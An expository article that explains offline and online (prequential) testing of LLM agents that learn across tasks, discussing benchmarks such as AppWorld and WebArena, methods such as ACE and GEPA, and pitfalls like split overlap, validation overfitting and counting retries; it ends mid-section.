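# Offline and Online Tests of LLM Agents That Learn from Their Own Experience

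## Agents that learn between tasks, and the two ways to test them

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads a task, takes an action such as clicking a button or running a line of code, reads the result, and continues until it stops or runs out of steps. Most agents start every task from the same point, so after placing a hundred orders on a shopping site, such an agent has no more information about the site than it had before the first. Some agents instead write down what worked after a task, revise their own instructions, or (more rarely) change the model itself, and use the result in the next task.

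Adaptation is any lasting change that an agent makes to its context, memory, skills or weights because of past tasks. The agent's learned state is what it carries from one task to the next. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes adaptation from learning within a single task, where an agent notices that it is stuck and tries something else. An agent that fails a search twice and succeeds on the third try has adapted only if something it learned carries over to the next task.

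Researchers test adaptation in two ways. In the offline protocol, the agent learns from a fixed set of training tasks, then experimenters freeze its learned state and score it on separate test tasks. In the online protocol, the agent attempts the test tasks one at a time in a sequence called a task stream, and experimenters score each attempt before the agent learns from it. Both protocols produce a success rate, and papers often print the two rates in the same table, although they measure somewhat different things.

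### What an agent can change

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024), in *StreamBench*, write an agent's answer ŷ to a task x as

ŷ = f( p(x, r(M)) | θ )

where M is a memory, r is a retriever that picks out the relevant entries, p is the template that turns task and entries into a prompt, and θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. An agent can in principle update any of the four.

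Most current methods leave θ unchanged and change the text that the model reads. They may rewrite the standing instructions, add entries to the memory, or save skills, which are routines or pieces of code that the agent can reuse. These categories overlap. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), for example, an agent extracts routines from finished tasks. From an order for dry cat food, it might keep "search for a product", with a blank for the product's name. The agent stores this routine in memory but uses it as a skill.

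A developer can also update the model's weights by training it further on records of its own attempts, either by imitating the successful ones or by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they led to a reward. Zhai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HyperAgent*, compare about ten such methods with their own, which leaves the weights unchanged. This training requires access to the weights, and Wu and colleagues point out that frequent updates to a large model are expensive. Storing lessons as text requires neither access to the weights nor further training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, also argue that people can read an adapted context and delete an entry that turns out to be wrong or private. But a written lesson helps only if the model notices and follows it, and it takes up room in the prompt each time.

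Both protocols work whichever of these an agent uses, and an experimenter can freeze weights as easily as notes.

### One agent under both protocols

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose an outdoor shop's website returns nothing for search queries longer than two words, and shows filters for size and price only after a successful search. An agent that types "waterproof hiking boots size 42 under 90 euros" gets an empty page. Eventually it tries "boots", sees the filters and finds the right pair. The lesson fits in a one-line note: "Search for a single noun, then filter." Suppose also that the agent solves one in four of the shop's tasks without this note and three in four with it.

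In the offline protocol, the experimenters prepare thirty training tasks on the site, such as finding a tent for four or the cheapest stove. The agent works through them, perhaps several times, revising its notes. The experimenters then freeze the notes and test the agent on twenty new tasks. The agent has the line for all twenty, but it can't save anything else it discovers during the test. It should solve about 15 of the 20 tasks.

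The online protocol has no training tasks. The agent starts the same twenty test tasks with empty notes. The experimenters score each attempt before the agent may revise its notes, so it can't learn from a task before being scored on it. If the agent learns the line from the fourth task, it has the line for only the last sixteen tasks. It should solve about 1 of the first four and 12 of the other sixteen, for a total of 13.

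To measure how much the notes help, the experimenters also need a stateless baseline, which is the same agent on the same tasks with nothing carried over. The baseline solves 5 of the 20 tasks. The gain is the adapting agent's score minus the baseline's, and it is 50 percentage points offline and 40 online, even though the agent uses the same line of text in both tests. If the agent had found that line only on the twelfth task, the online gain would have dropped to 20 points. The offline gain would have stayed the same as long as the agent found the line at some point during the thirty training tasks. An offline score therefore measures the finished notes, while an online score also depends on how many tasks passed before the agent had them.

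### Splits and the three main benchmarks

The offline protocol needs at least two groups of tasks, and careful studies use three. The agent learns from the training split. The developers use the validation split to choose between versions of the learned state, such as an old set of notes and a revised one. The test split is for the final score. Its tasks must be held out, meaning they never contribute to the learned state under test. Choosing the version with the best test score breaks that rule, even if the agent never reads a test task. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) separates the three groups by task identifier. An earlier version used 40 tasks for learning, 10 for validation and 20 for the held-out test. Six of those 20 involved a permission error that never came up in the learning tasks, so the agent could not have practised the remedy.

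Three benchmarks come up throughout this literature.

**AppWorld** simulates nine everyday apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify. The agent writes code that calls the apps' programming interfaces (APIs). The 750 tasks come from 250 scenarios with three variants each, and automatic tests compare the apps' databases before and after to check that the agent made every change the task required and no others. Zhai and colleagues list 105 training tasks, 60 development (validation) tasks, 168 "normal" test tasks and 417 "challenge" test tasks, which take longer and may involve apps absent from training. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) defines two scores. Task goal completion is the percentage of tasks on which the agent passes every test. Scenario goal completion is the percentage of scenarios in which it completes all the variants, which is much stricter. An agent that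 solved two of the three variants in every scenario would score 67% on the first measure and zero on the second.

**WebArena** (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a set of working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code repository, which researchers run on their own machines. Its 812 tasks come from 241 templates, and scoring depends on whether the agent reached the goal, regardless of the steps it took.

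**Mind2Web**, by Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), has 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, stored as snapshots, and scores each step against what a human demonstrator did. It has 1,009 training tasks and three test splits that are increasingly different from them: new tasks on mostly familiar websites (252), new websites (177), and new domains (912).

The tasks in a benchmark limit which protocols it can support. WebArena has only test tasks, so Wang and colleagues tested their method on it only online. They ran both online and offline tests on Mind2Web, which has a training set.

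Repetition within a benchmark also affects offline and online tests differently. AppWorld keeps all three variants of a scenario in the same split, so an offline learner never trains on a variant of a test task. An online learner working through the test split does meet these variants, and by the third it may have learned from the other two. A published split also doesn't guarantee that the test tasks are new. *AdaptAgent* (2024) measured the overlap in wording between Mind2Web's training tasks and its cross-task test set and found pairs of highly similar tasks across the two. It then pooled the two sets and divided them again.

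Some papers use "offline" to mean something other than the offline protocol. Wu and colleagues use it for ordinary benchmarks in which the agent does not learn, and Deng and colleagues use it for saved web pages as opposed to live ones.

### From 2024 to 2026

Agents that learn from experience existed before these tests. Wu and colleagues mention several, including Reflexion, which retries the same tasks after reflecting on its failures, and ExpeL, which applies lessons from earlier tasks to different ones. They built *StreamBench* because, they argued, existing benchmarks measured a model's initial ability and ignored whether it improved. They took seven existing datasets, from database queries to medical diagnosis, shuffled each into a stream, and told the agent after every answer whether it was right. In the same year, *Agent Workflow Memory* tested one method in both the offline and online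 scenarios.

Two papers from 2025 drew attention to written memory. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) let a model build up a page of strategies and code snippets during the test, without giving it the answers. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE) keeps its lessons as a list of separate entries, called a "playbook", and was tested both offline and online.

In 2026, attention moved to streams of tasks. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, argued that chaining tasks from existing benchmarks cannot isolate learning, because those tasks are independent by design and a strong model can do well on them without remembering anything. They built streams in six domains around hidden regularities that an agent can discover only by doing the tasks, such as one database's odd naming conventions. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five streams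 of 100 subtasks, ordered by difficulty and by the opportunity to reuse skills. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) pairs each run on a stream of financial work with a second run that wipes the agent's state before every task. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) tests whether a skill is reusable by varying a task's data and wording while keeping its structure.

Other work from the same year questioned whether performance on a stream is enough. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) adds separate measures for held-out tasks and for forgetting. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) sets tasks aside before building the stream, then periodically pauses learning to test the agent on them. Its online test therefore includes a frozen test, which is the core of the offline protocol.

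### Where the tasks come from, and what the agent is told

Offline and online tests differ in where the learning tasks come from. An offline test takes them from a training set, while an online test uses the test stream itself. What feedback the agent gets about its success is a separate question. The two are easy to confuse because training sets usually come with the answers and live use usually does not.

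The agent's feedback may be ground truth, execution feedback, or self-judgment. Ground truth means correct answers, or verdicts from a grader that knows them. It may be a complete human demonstration, an answer alone, or a single bit for right or wrong. Execution feedback is what the environment returns while the agent works, such as an error message or an API reply, and it does not establish whether the agent solved the task. In the outdoor shop, the empty results page and the order confirmation are both execution feedback, and the confirmation appears whether or not the boots are the right size. Self-judgment is a model's own verdict on an attempt.

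Zhang and colleagues tested all four combinations of task source and ground truth. They ran ACE offline and online on two finance benchmarks, and under each protocol they ran it with and without the correct answers available to the component that draws the lessons. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of online learning with a grader. On a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, its agents start with no stored experience and add to it during the test, but only from tasks that earned full marks.

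| Learning tasks come from | Ground truth reaches the agent | No ground truth reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A training set (offline) | Wang and colleagues on Mind2Web: human demonstrations | Zhang and colleagues on AppWorld, in one of their runs: execution feedback |
| The test stream (online) | Wu and colleagues: right or wrong after each answer. Hu and colleagues: full marks decide what enters memory | Suzgun and colleagues: the model assesses its own answers. Wang and colleagues on WebArena: a model judges each attempt |

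In every cell, the experimenters have the correct answers, which they need to score the agent. The columns differ only in whether the agent receives any of that information. It can receive some indirectly. Mind2Web's standard scoring, for example, evaluates each step separately and supplies the correct earlier actions, so at step five the agent's input includes the correct first four actions.

The right-hand column matters because a deployed agent is rarely given the correct answers. Wu and colleagues observe that these often take too much work to obtain for each request. For a coding request, someone would have to write the code that the user asked the agent to write. They regard a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as a more realistic signal, but many users don't give even that. An agent that improves on labelled training tasks has shown that it can learn when given correct answers, but not that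 it would improve by itself in the outdoor shop, where nobody checks the parcel.

When there is no answer key, a model usually judges the results instead, and it is often wrong. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), which covers agents that handle images and video as well as text, the strongest judges are 62.9% to 72% accurate on fixed sets of outputs. A judge may accept a failed attempt because the log records a success. An agent that learns can carry such a mistake into later tasks. Suppose the shopping agent forgets the size filter, orders the wrong boots, sees the confirmation page and counts the order as a success. It then saves the routine without the filter and uses it for the next customer.

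## The offline protocol, from training tasks to a frozen agent

The offline protocol follows the usual pattern of machine learning, in which developers train a system on one set of examples and test it on another. When the learned state is text, a model reads the record of each attempt and extracts lessons from it, and the agent may go through the training tasks several times. The whole procedure looks like this:

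```
state ← starting notes
versions ← [state]
repeat for several passes:
    for each training task:
        attempt ← run the agent on the task with state
        lessons ← reflect on attempt and any feedback
        state   ← add lessons to state
    save a copy of state in versions
best ← the version with the highest validation score
for each test task:
    run the agent once with best, and record the score
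    discard anything the agent tries to save
```

Without the last line, the agent could use notes from one test task on the next, so this would be an online test of an agent that had already learned from the training tasks.

Scoring each task once means the agent gets no second try after a failure. Experimenters can still repeat the whole test with the same frozen state and average the results, which is useful because a model rarely acts the same way twice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, ran sixteen frozen agents eight times each over two benchmarks. The standard deviation between runs of the same agent was about 2 to 5 percentage points. The average effect of learning ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 6.6, so a small gain could easily have appeared as a loss in a single run.

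### ACE and its playbook

ACE, the playbook method from *Agentic Context Engineering*, divides learning among three roles, all played by DeepSeek-V3.1 in the main experiments. The generator attempts a task with the current playbook and marks the entries that helped or misled it. The reflector reads the attempt and identifies what went right or wrong, revising its analysis up to five times. It may also see the correct answer, which raised ACE's scores on finance tasks. The curator then turns the analysis into a few short playbook entries.

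Ordinary code, not a language model, merges these entries into the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and two counters that record how often the generator marked it helpful or harmful. The code appends new entries, updates the counters on existing ones, and removes near-duplicates. In the outdoor shop, the reflector might report that a seven-word search returned an empty page, and the curator might write "Search for a single noun, then filter." The code would add this as entry 14 and leave the other thirteen unchanged. ACE updates the playbook after every training task and makes up to five passes through the training set.

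Zhang and colleagues chose small updates because of a failure they call context collapse. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model rewrites its entire memory at every step, on AppWorld. After 60 steps, the memory contained 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no memory.

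That is one incident in one run, but Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea directly by running ACE offline with and without its itemised updates. ACE completed 67.3% of the tasks in AppWorld's normal test split with full rewrites and 76.2% with itemised updates. About 70% of its gain over the stateless baseline therefore depended on how it stored the lessons. An offline experimenter has some protection against a collapse, because they would see it in the validation scores and could go back to the saved version from step 60.

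More passes help only sometimes. On the same AppWorld split, ACE reached 72.0% after one pass and 76.2% after several. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (Ye, He et al., 2026) ran ACE on a benchmark for labelling terms in financial documents. The playbook grew from 12,000 tokens after the first pass to 79,000 at the end, while accuracy fell from 71% to 70%.

### GEPA and selection among prompts

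Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, take a different approach. Where ACE extends one playbook, GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) maintains a pool of complete prompts and lets them compete. It first divides the training data into feedback tasks, which supply lessons, and validation tasks, which supply only scores. Each round then works as follows:

1. GEPA picks a parent prompt from the pool and runs it on a small batch of feedback tasks.
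2. A model reads the records, along with any comments from the grader such as compiler errors, and rewrites the prompt.
3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch and drops it unless its average score beats the parent's.
4. If the new prompt passes, GEPA scores it on every validation task and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

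GEPA chooses a parent differently from how it chooses the winner. Suppose there are eight validation tasks. Prompt A solves tasks 1 to 6, prompt B solves 5 to 8, and prompt C solves only 5 and 6. A greedy method would always build on A. GEPA rules out C as a parent because A does at least as well on every task, but it keeps B, which solves two tasks that A can't. According to *AdaGEPA* (2026), GEPA then picks among the remaining prompts with probability proportional to the number of validation tasks on which each has or ties for the best score. A has six such tasks and B has four, so GEPA would pick A 60% of the time and B 40%. In a test with a small model on four benchmarks, this rule improved scores by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the best prompt.

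This validation takes many rollouts, or complete attempts at a task. Zhang and colleagues report that on AppWorld GEPA needed 1,434 rollouts, while ACE, which has no such validation loop, needed 357. In a second, more detailed count, GEPA used 429 rollouts to write prompts and 1,026 to validate them, the equivalent of eighteen full runs through the 57 validation tasks.

The second count lists more rollouts for ACE (2,075) than for GEPA (1,455), but it seems to treat each of ACE's model calls as a rollout. Tokens are a safer comparison, and ACE read 39 million to GEPA's 204 million. However, ACE made only one pass through the training tasks in that run. At the same rate, it would have read 196 million tokens in five passes, almost as many as GEPA.

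### What a validation score is worth

Choosing a version by its validation score makes sense only if the score predicts performance on new tasks. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) identifies this assumption in GEPA and in SkillOpt, a method that makes small edits to a skill and keeps each one only if it raises the validation score above the previous best.

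The assumption is weakest when there are many versions and few validation tasks. Suppose there are twenty versions of an agent's notes, each good enough to solve half of all possible tasks. If the experimenters try every version on 20 validation tasks, and luck affects each version independently, the best one will solve about 14. Its validation score will be 70%, but it will still solve only half of any new tasks, so the final score has to come from a third set of tasks.

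*Beneath the Surface* is close to this situation, with about 20 validation tasks and 20 rounds of search. It tests GEPA and three methods from 2026, each with two agent programs on two benchmarks, one on banking and one on computer terminal work. Success on the held-out tasks improved in ten of the sixteen runs, but in only one of GEPA's four. When Wang and colleagues tested the frozen agents on related benchmarks, seven of the sixteen did better than the original agent.

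Average scores also hid losses on individual tasks. Each of the sixteen agents failed all eight runs of at least one task that the original agent had solved at least once, and one agent gained 5.2 points overall while failing every run of ten such tasks. Some of these losses are due to chance, since an agent that solves a task one time in eight will fail eight times in a row about a third of the time. But they are still a reason to compare agents task by task before replacing one with another.

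The method of Ye and colleagues, Meta Context Engineering (MCE), also uses validation scores to choose the learning procedure itself. One agent writes a procedure, which might explain how to group errors or when to prune old notes. A second agent follows it on the training tasks and produces a context. The first agent then looks at how past procedures scored and writes a better one. In symbols, MCE looks for

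s\* = argmax over s of J_val(c\*(s)), where c\*(s) = argmax over c of J_train(c; s)

Here s is a learning procedure, c is a context, and J_train and J_val are scores on the training and validation tasks.

On the financial labelling benchmark, Ye and colleagues report 75% accuracy for MCE, 71% for ACE, 66% for GEPA and 58% for the unaided model. MCE needed 450 rollouts to reach its best training accuracy, compared with 2,169 for ACE. Their headline figure, an average relative improvement of 89% over the unaided model across five benchmarks, is less informative because more than half of it comes from a chemistry benchmark on which the score rose from 6% to 20%. All five benchmarks consist of questions with a single answer, and Ye and colleagues expect that MCE may struggle when attempts are long and complex, as an agent's often are.

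### A ladder of held-out tests

"Unseen" test tasks may differ from the training tasks in a single detail or come from another field. The table orders the possibilities by how much they differ from the training tasks, again for an agent that trained in the outdoor shop.

| Test tasks | Example | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| New instances of a known template | Find boots in size 44 instead of 42 | The agent learned a routine and not just an answer |
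| New templates on the same site | Return a tent | It learned how this site works |
| New sites or apps | Find boots in a different shop | It learned something about shops in general |
| New domains | Book a train ticket | It learned general habits, such as checking the result before finishing |

How broadly an agent's lessons need to transfer depends on what the agent is for. The note about single-noun searches is very useful in the shop where the agent learned it, but it might do harm in a shop with a better search engine. A company that wants an agent for one website may need only success on new templates. A claim that an agent has become more capable in general needs evidence from tests of broader transfer.

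Some benchmarks test the levels separately. *Trace2World* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, has 256 tasks that put new names or items into familiar workflows, 512 that use withheld workflows, and 176 in ten apps withheld from training. *MAGNET* (2026) has one test set for new apps in familiar domains and another for three completely withheld domains, including weather. Mind2Web likewise has separate test splits for new tasks, new websites and new domains.

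AppWorld's normal test split covers new templates with 56 scenarios, and its challenge split covers new apps with 139. *ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that every challenge task requires at least one API from Amazon or Gmail, while no training task requires either. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) notes that the two apps are also absent from the development and normal test splits. An agent can still look up their documentation during the test. Because the average AppWorld task involves 1.8 apps, many challenge tasks probably also include a familiar app. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) counts 735 tasks in the benchmark, down from 750 in the first version, with 90 for training instead of 105.

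The challenge tasks are harder for all agents, so a low score on them does not by itself mean that lessons failed to transfer. Zhang and colleagues' stateless baseline completed 63.7% of the normal tasks and 41.5% of the challenge tasks. The gain over this baseline is more informative. ACE's offline gain was larger on the challenge split (15.8 points) than on the normal split (12.5 points), so at least some of its playbook must have been useful in tasks that called for an unfamiliar app.

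*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) designs its training and test tasks to be related but not nearly identical. Zhou, Liu and colleagues argue that memorising is enough if the tasks are nearly identical, and that training can't help if they are unrelated. The benchmark has 24 groups of business tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each group has five training and five test tasks set in one simulated company, with its own rules that no model could know in advance, such as when an invoice expires. Each training task reveals a few of the rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. For example, a test task might need both a priority rule and a blacklist rule that never appeared together in training.

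Given the correct answers to the training tasks, four agents improved by 5.2 to 16.4 points. The best reached about 67%, while a model given all the rules outright reached 91.6%, so the agents either missed many of the rules or failed to apply them. The size of the gains needs careful interpretation because Zhou and colleagues accepted a group into the benchmark only if a trial agent improved by roughly 10 to 30 points after seeing the training answers. *GDPevo* is thus useful for comparing agents, but it doesn't measure how often experience helps in business tasks generally.

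Zhou and colleagues also tested skills learned in one field on tasks from another, using one group each from customer management, business administration and finance. Skills learned from correct answers lowered the score in five of the six combinations, by up to 5 points. This is weak evidence because each combination had only five test tasks, but it is consistent with the example of the single-noun search.

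### How a held-out test goes wrong

The most common problem is overlap between the splits. Exact copies are easy to remove. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), for example, deletes any test input that also appears in the training data. But a search for copies misses different inputs with the same solution, such as "boots in size 42" and "boots in size 44". *Android in the Wild* (2023) blanked out the subject or the verb of each instruction to group similar instructions under one template, then put all instructions with the same template in the same split.

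Many studies still divide tasks at random. *CORE* (2026) randomly assigns 70% of the tasks in an Android benchmark to training and 30% to the test. The effect of a random split depends on how many tasks share a template. If every template had three variants, as in AppWorld, a random 70:30 split would leave 91% of the test tasks with at least one other variant of the same template in the training set. Experimenters might then believe they were testing the agent on new templates when most of the test tasks were new instances of templates from training.

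Agents with file access can also find the answers on their own. *GDPevo* therefore runs every attempt in a separate container that holds only approved files, so the agent can't open the grader, the answer folder or the records of earlier attempts. A subtler leak occurs if the test tasks were in the underlying model's training data. This also raises the stateless baseline's score, so it distorts the agent's gain over that baseline less than it distorts the agent's score.

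Experimenters can spoil a test by choosing settings according to test scores, even if nothing leaks to the agent. Fang and colleagues used AppWorld's development split to choose settings such as the learning rate, as they should. On a second benchmark, FTRL, they followed an earlier team's procedure and chose them on the test split. They treated every method the same way, so the ranking may still be roughly right, but the scores are probably too high. The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of method. When Zhang and colleagues varied how many times ACE's reflector revises its analysis, the result on AppWorld's normal test split ranged from 69.0% to 74.4%. Such a comparison is harmless once the settings are final, but if experimenters use it to choose the settings, they are using the test tasks as validation tasks.

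The same thing happens more slowly when a whole field uses one test set for years. Even if twenty teams each run their final test only once, the best result, which readers remember, is partly due to luck, just like the best of the twenty versions above. AppWorld faces this risk because its test splits are public and have a leaderboard. The surest remedy is to use new tasks, which have become easier to make. The automated pipeline behind *GDPevo* produced 120 in under two days.

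### Transfer without learning during use

A gain on a clean offline test means that lessons from some tasks helped with others. It is also easier to find out which lessons mattered when the agent is frozen than when its notes change after every task. In eight cases, *Beneath the Surface* took two groups of changes from a finished agent and added each group separately to the original agent. The complete set of changes worked better than either group alone in six cases. In the other two, one group alone worked better than the complete set, so some of what the agent had learned made it perform worse.

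But testing a frozen agent doesn't measure how well it would learn on the job. Suppose the outdoor shop replaces its search engine halfway through the test, and a search for "boots" now returns four thousand results. The agent will keep searching for single nouns because it follows its notes, and its score will fall. Another agent with the same notes but a better way of revising them would get the same score. Experimenters have to let the agents learn during the scored test to tell the two apart.

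## The online protocol, scoring each task before learning from it

The online protocol has one rule: the agent must attempt each task with a learned state that comes only from earlier tasks.

Let x₁, x₂, …, x_N be the tasks in the stream, and let Mₜ be the learned state with which the agent starts task t. Each task has three steps:

```
yₜ   = attempt(xₜ, Mₜ)
sₜ   = score(yₜ)
Mₜ₊₁ = update(Mₜ, xₜ, yₜ, fₜ)
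```

Here yₜ is the attempt, sₜ is its score, and fₜ is whatever feedback the agent receives. Because each update adds one finished task, Mₜ can depend only on tasks 1 to t−1. The stream score is the mean of these first scores:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Each score must be for the attempt the agent made before it learned anything from that task. The grader can run after the update, and experimenters can even compute all the scores at the end.

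Every task is therefore a test task first and a training task afterwards, so it is held out only for the state that first attempts it. Experimenters don't need to set any tasks aside, which helps when a benchmark is small, but the score covers N different states instead of one. In the outdoor shop, the online result of 13 out of 20 combines four tasks attempted with empty notes and sixteen attempted with the useful line. The state left after the last task, which a company would go on using, is never scored.

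The rule also applies to developers. If they run ten versions of an agent on one stream and report only the best score, they have used scores on late tasks to decide how the agent should learn from early ones. They need a separate stream for choosing settings.

### Prequential evaluation

Statisticians call this prequential evaluation, from "predictive" and "sequential", a term that goes back to Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. For example, a weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain and sees whether it rains before preparing the next forecast, so the forecaster's record contains only predictions made before their outcomes were known. Researchers who study data streams, such as sensor readings, call the same scheme "test-then-train". Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, follow it explicitly in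 the largest experiment discussed below.

A prequential score tends to be lower than the final learner's score on a held-out test because it includes the learner's early mistakes. If the data come from one unchanging source, the difference shrinks as the stream gets longer, but agent streams are too short to rely on this. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, estimating a success rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence requires 18,444 independent observations. WebArena has 812 tasks, and some streams have fewer than 50, so early failures and luck both strongly affect the score.

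Forecasting also differs from agent work in where the feedback comes from. A weather forecaster needs no grader, because the next day's weather can be used both to score the forecast and to improve later ones. An agent's score comes from the experimenters' grader, but the agent may have to learn from something else.

### Agent Workflow Memory's loop

*Agent Workflow Memory* is an example of learning without the grader. Wang and colleagues run it separately on each WebArena website, so nothing the agent learns on the shopping site carries over to the code repository. On the map site, the agent starts with a memory that describes only its built-in actions, such as clicking and typing.

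Suppose the first task is to find a certain museum. The agent works through the site until it stops or runs out of steps. A language model then reads the record of the attempt and returns 1 if the agent seems to have succeeded and 0 if not. If the verdict is 1, a model extracts one or more workflows from the record and replaces details such as the museum's name with blanks. Each workflow has a short description of its purpose and a series of steps, and each step gives what the page shows, why the agent acts, and the action in executable form. The agent adds the workflows to its memory before moving on to the next task. If the verdict is 0, it moves on without adding anything.

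Later workflows can build on earlier ones. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that first learned a workflow for finding a place by its name. When it later had to find a zip code, the agent followed the first steps of that workflow, added the missing ones, and saved the result as a new workflow.

The model's judgment of its own attempt determines only what enters the memory. WebArena's checker scores the attempt, but the agent never sees the score, so nothing corrects its mistaken judgments.

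Two other early tests, *StreamBench* and *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, used the same sequence of attempt, score and update. *StreamBench* gave the agent right-or-wrong feedback, while *Dynamic Cheatsheet* did not.

### Fourteen ways to learn on the same streams

These methods are hard to compare because their tasks, models and feedback differ. Mirtaheri and colleagues held all three constant. They compared fourteen ways of adapting one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, against a stateless baseline. Their 109 tasks come from four environments: a code repository, a simulated file system in AppWorld, a simulated science laboratory and a financial database. Every method worked through each environment's tasks in the same five random orders.

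On each task, the agent first makes 16 parallel attempts, all with the same learned state, and the task's score is the fraction that succeed. The agent then adapts and makes at least one more round of 16 attempts on the same task, which gives it more experience but doesn't count towards the score. Using 16 attempts makes each task's score depend much less on luck, and counting only the first round ensures that the agent is scored on a task before it learns from it.

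The simplest method leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts complete records of past attempts into the prompt, up to about 76,000 tokens. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried four versions. The best keeps one successful attempt per task and stops adding records once it reaches the token limit. A second method changes the weights by reinforcement learning. It makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt did better than the average of its round, and less likely if it did worse. The table shows the success rates in percent for each method and for the two together.

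| Environment | Tasks | Stateless baseline | Reinforcement learning | Past attempts in context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 22 | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| File system | 21 | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Science laboratory | 22 | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Financial database | 44 | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Mean of the four | 109 | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

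Keeping past attempts in context raises the score by 20.6 points. Mirtaheri and colleagues chose the best of four versions after seeing the results, which slightly inflates its score, but even the weakest version reached 43.5%.

The evidence that reinforcement learning adds a further gain is weaker. With the best version, it raised the mean by 2.2 points. The change was positive in four of the five orders and ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 6.7. The evidence is stronger for a version that also includes failed attempts in the context, where reinforcement learning added 6.3 points and improved the result in all 20 combinations of environment and order. It also added 6.4 and 4.3 points in two further environments, though Mirtaheri and colleagues tested only one order in each.

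Changing the weights doesn't always help. A third method, self-distillation, trains the model to imitate the predictions it makes after seeing a successful attempt or the feedback on a failed one. Used alone, it scored 27.1%, slightly below the baseline, although it had three rounds per task to learn from instead of two.

#### Fewer searches and fewer checks

In the records, the agent spent fewer steps reading code, looking up API documentation and surveying the laboratory's rooms when it had past attempts in context, as one would hope, since it had already seen that information.

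But the agent with past attempts also began to skip checks that depended on the current task. On the financial database, it increasingly submitted a repaired query without running any query first. By the last task of one order, the stateless agent queried the database before submitting in all 16 attempts, while the agent with past attempts did so in none of its 16. Neither agent solved that task, so skipping the check didn't lower the score there. Skipping a check can let an error through, as it did on a bill-splitting task in AppWorld. The agent with past attempts read the correct total of $119, then asked each of three roommates for $31.25 instead of $29.75 and submitted without looking at the requests again.

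Adding reinforcement learning brought back many of these checks, but the searches stayed rare. On the bill-splitting task, 6 of 16 attempts succeeded at baseline, 10 with past attempts in context, and all 16 with both past attempts and reinforcement learning. Mirtaheri and colleagues don't claim that the extra checks caused the higher scores. To find out, they would have to force some agents to check and prevent others from checking.

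#### What the grader supplies

All this learning depends on ground truth from the benchmark's grader, which returns a verdict, a reward, and a comment after every attempt. The comment gives details such as the number of tests that passed, and in AppWorld it also identifies the first requirement the agent failed. The best context method uses the verdict to choose which attempts to keep, and reinforcement learning uses the reward to change the model's weights.

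The agent also gets 32 graded attempts at each task over two rounds. If it solves a task only one time in ten, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 independent attempts, and the grader identifies any that succeed. A deployed agent with a single attempt would have a 10% chance of producing a useful example, and might not recognise it. The stream score fairly measures how much earlier tasks help with later ones, but the agent has far more to learn from than it would in the outdoor shop.

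Even this grader can be wrong. In the last database task mentioned above, the agent had to count loans in two categories, and the instructions didn't specify a row order. In the attempts that Mirtaheri and colleagues describe, the grader rejected the answer for not listing the other category first.

### Counting retries

Many papers that describe their tests as online also count attempts that the agent made after learning from the task. In the simplest case, an agent that fails receives feedback and tries again, and the experimenters count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

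*Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score. Its method, OMCE, learns when to use past experience and in what form. The paper compares OMCE with Reflexion, which retries failed tasks but carries nothing over to the next one. The results below are for MultiChallenge, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, with GPT-5.2 as the model.

| Method | First attempt | Within four attempts |
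|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 52.8% | 70.1% |
| Reflexion | 52.8% | 98.2% |
| OMCE (better version) | 67.4% | 97.1% |

Reflexion has the best score within four attempts even though it shows no adaptation, since its first attempt at the last task is no better informed than its first attempt at the first task. Its score rises partly because of the extra attempts, which also raise the model alone to 70.1%, and partly because of the feedback. OMCE's 14.6-point advantage appears only in the first column.

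Scoring an agent on whether it succeeds within four attempts measures how well it can repair a failure once it knows it has failed. This is useful for a programmer whose tests catch a mistake before anyone runs the code, but less useful for the shopping agent, which finds out about the wrong boots only after they have shipped, if at all.

### Passing over the same tasks again

Experimenters may also run the agent through the whole stream several times and average the scores from every pass. From the second pass on, the agent is scored on tasks it has already learned from.

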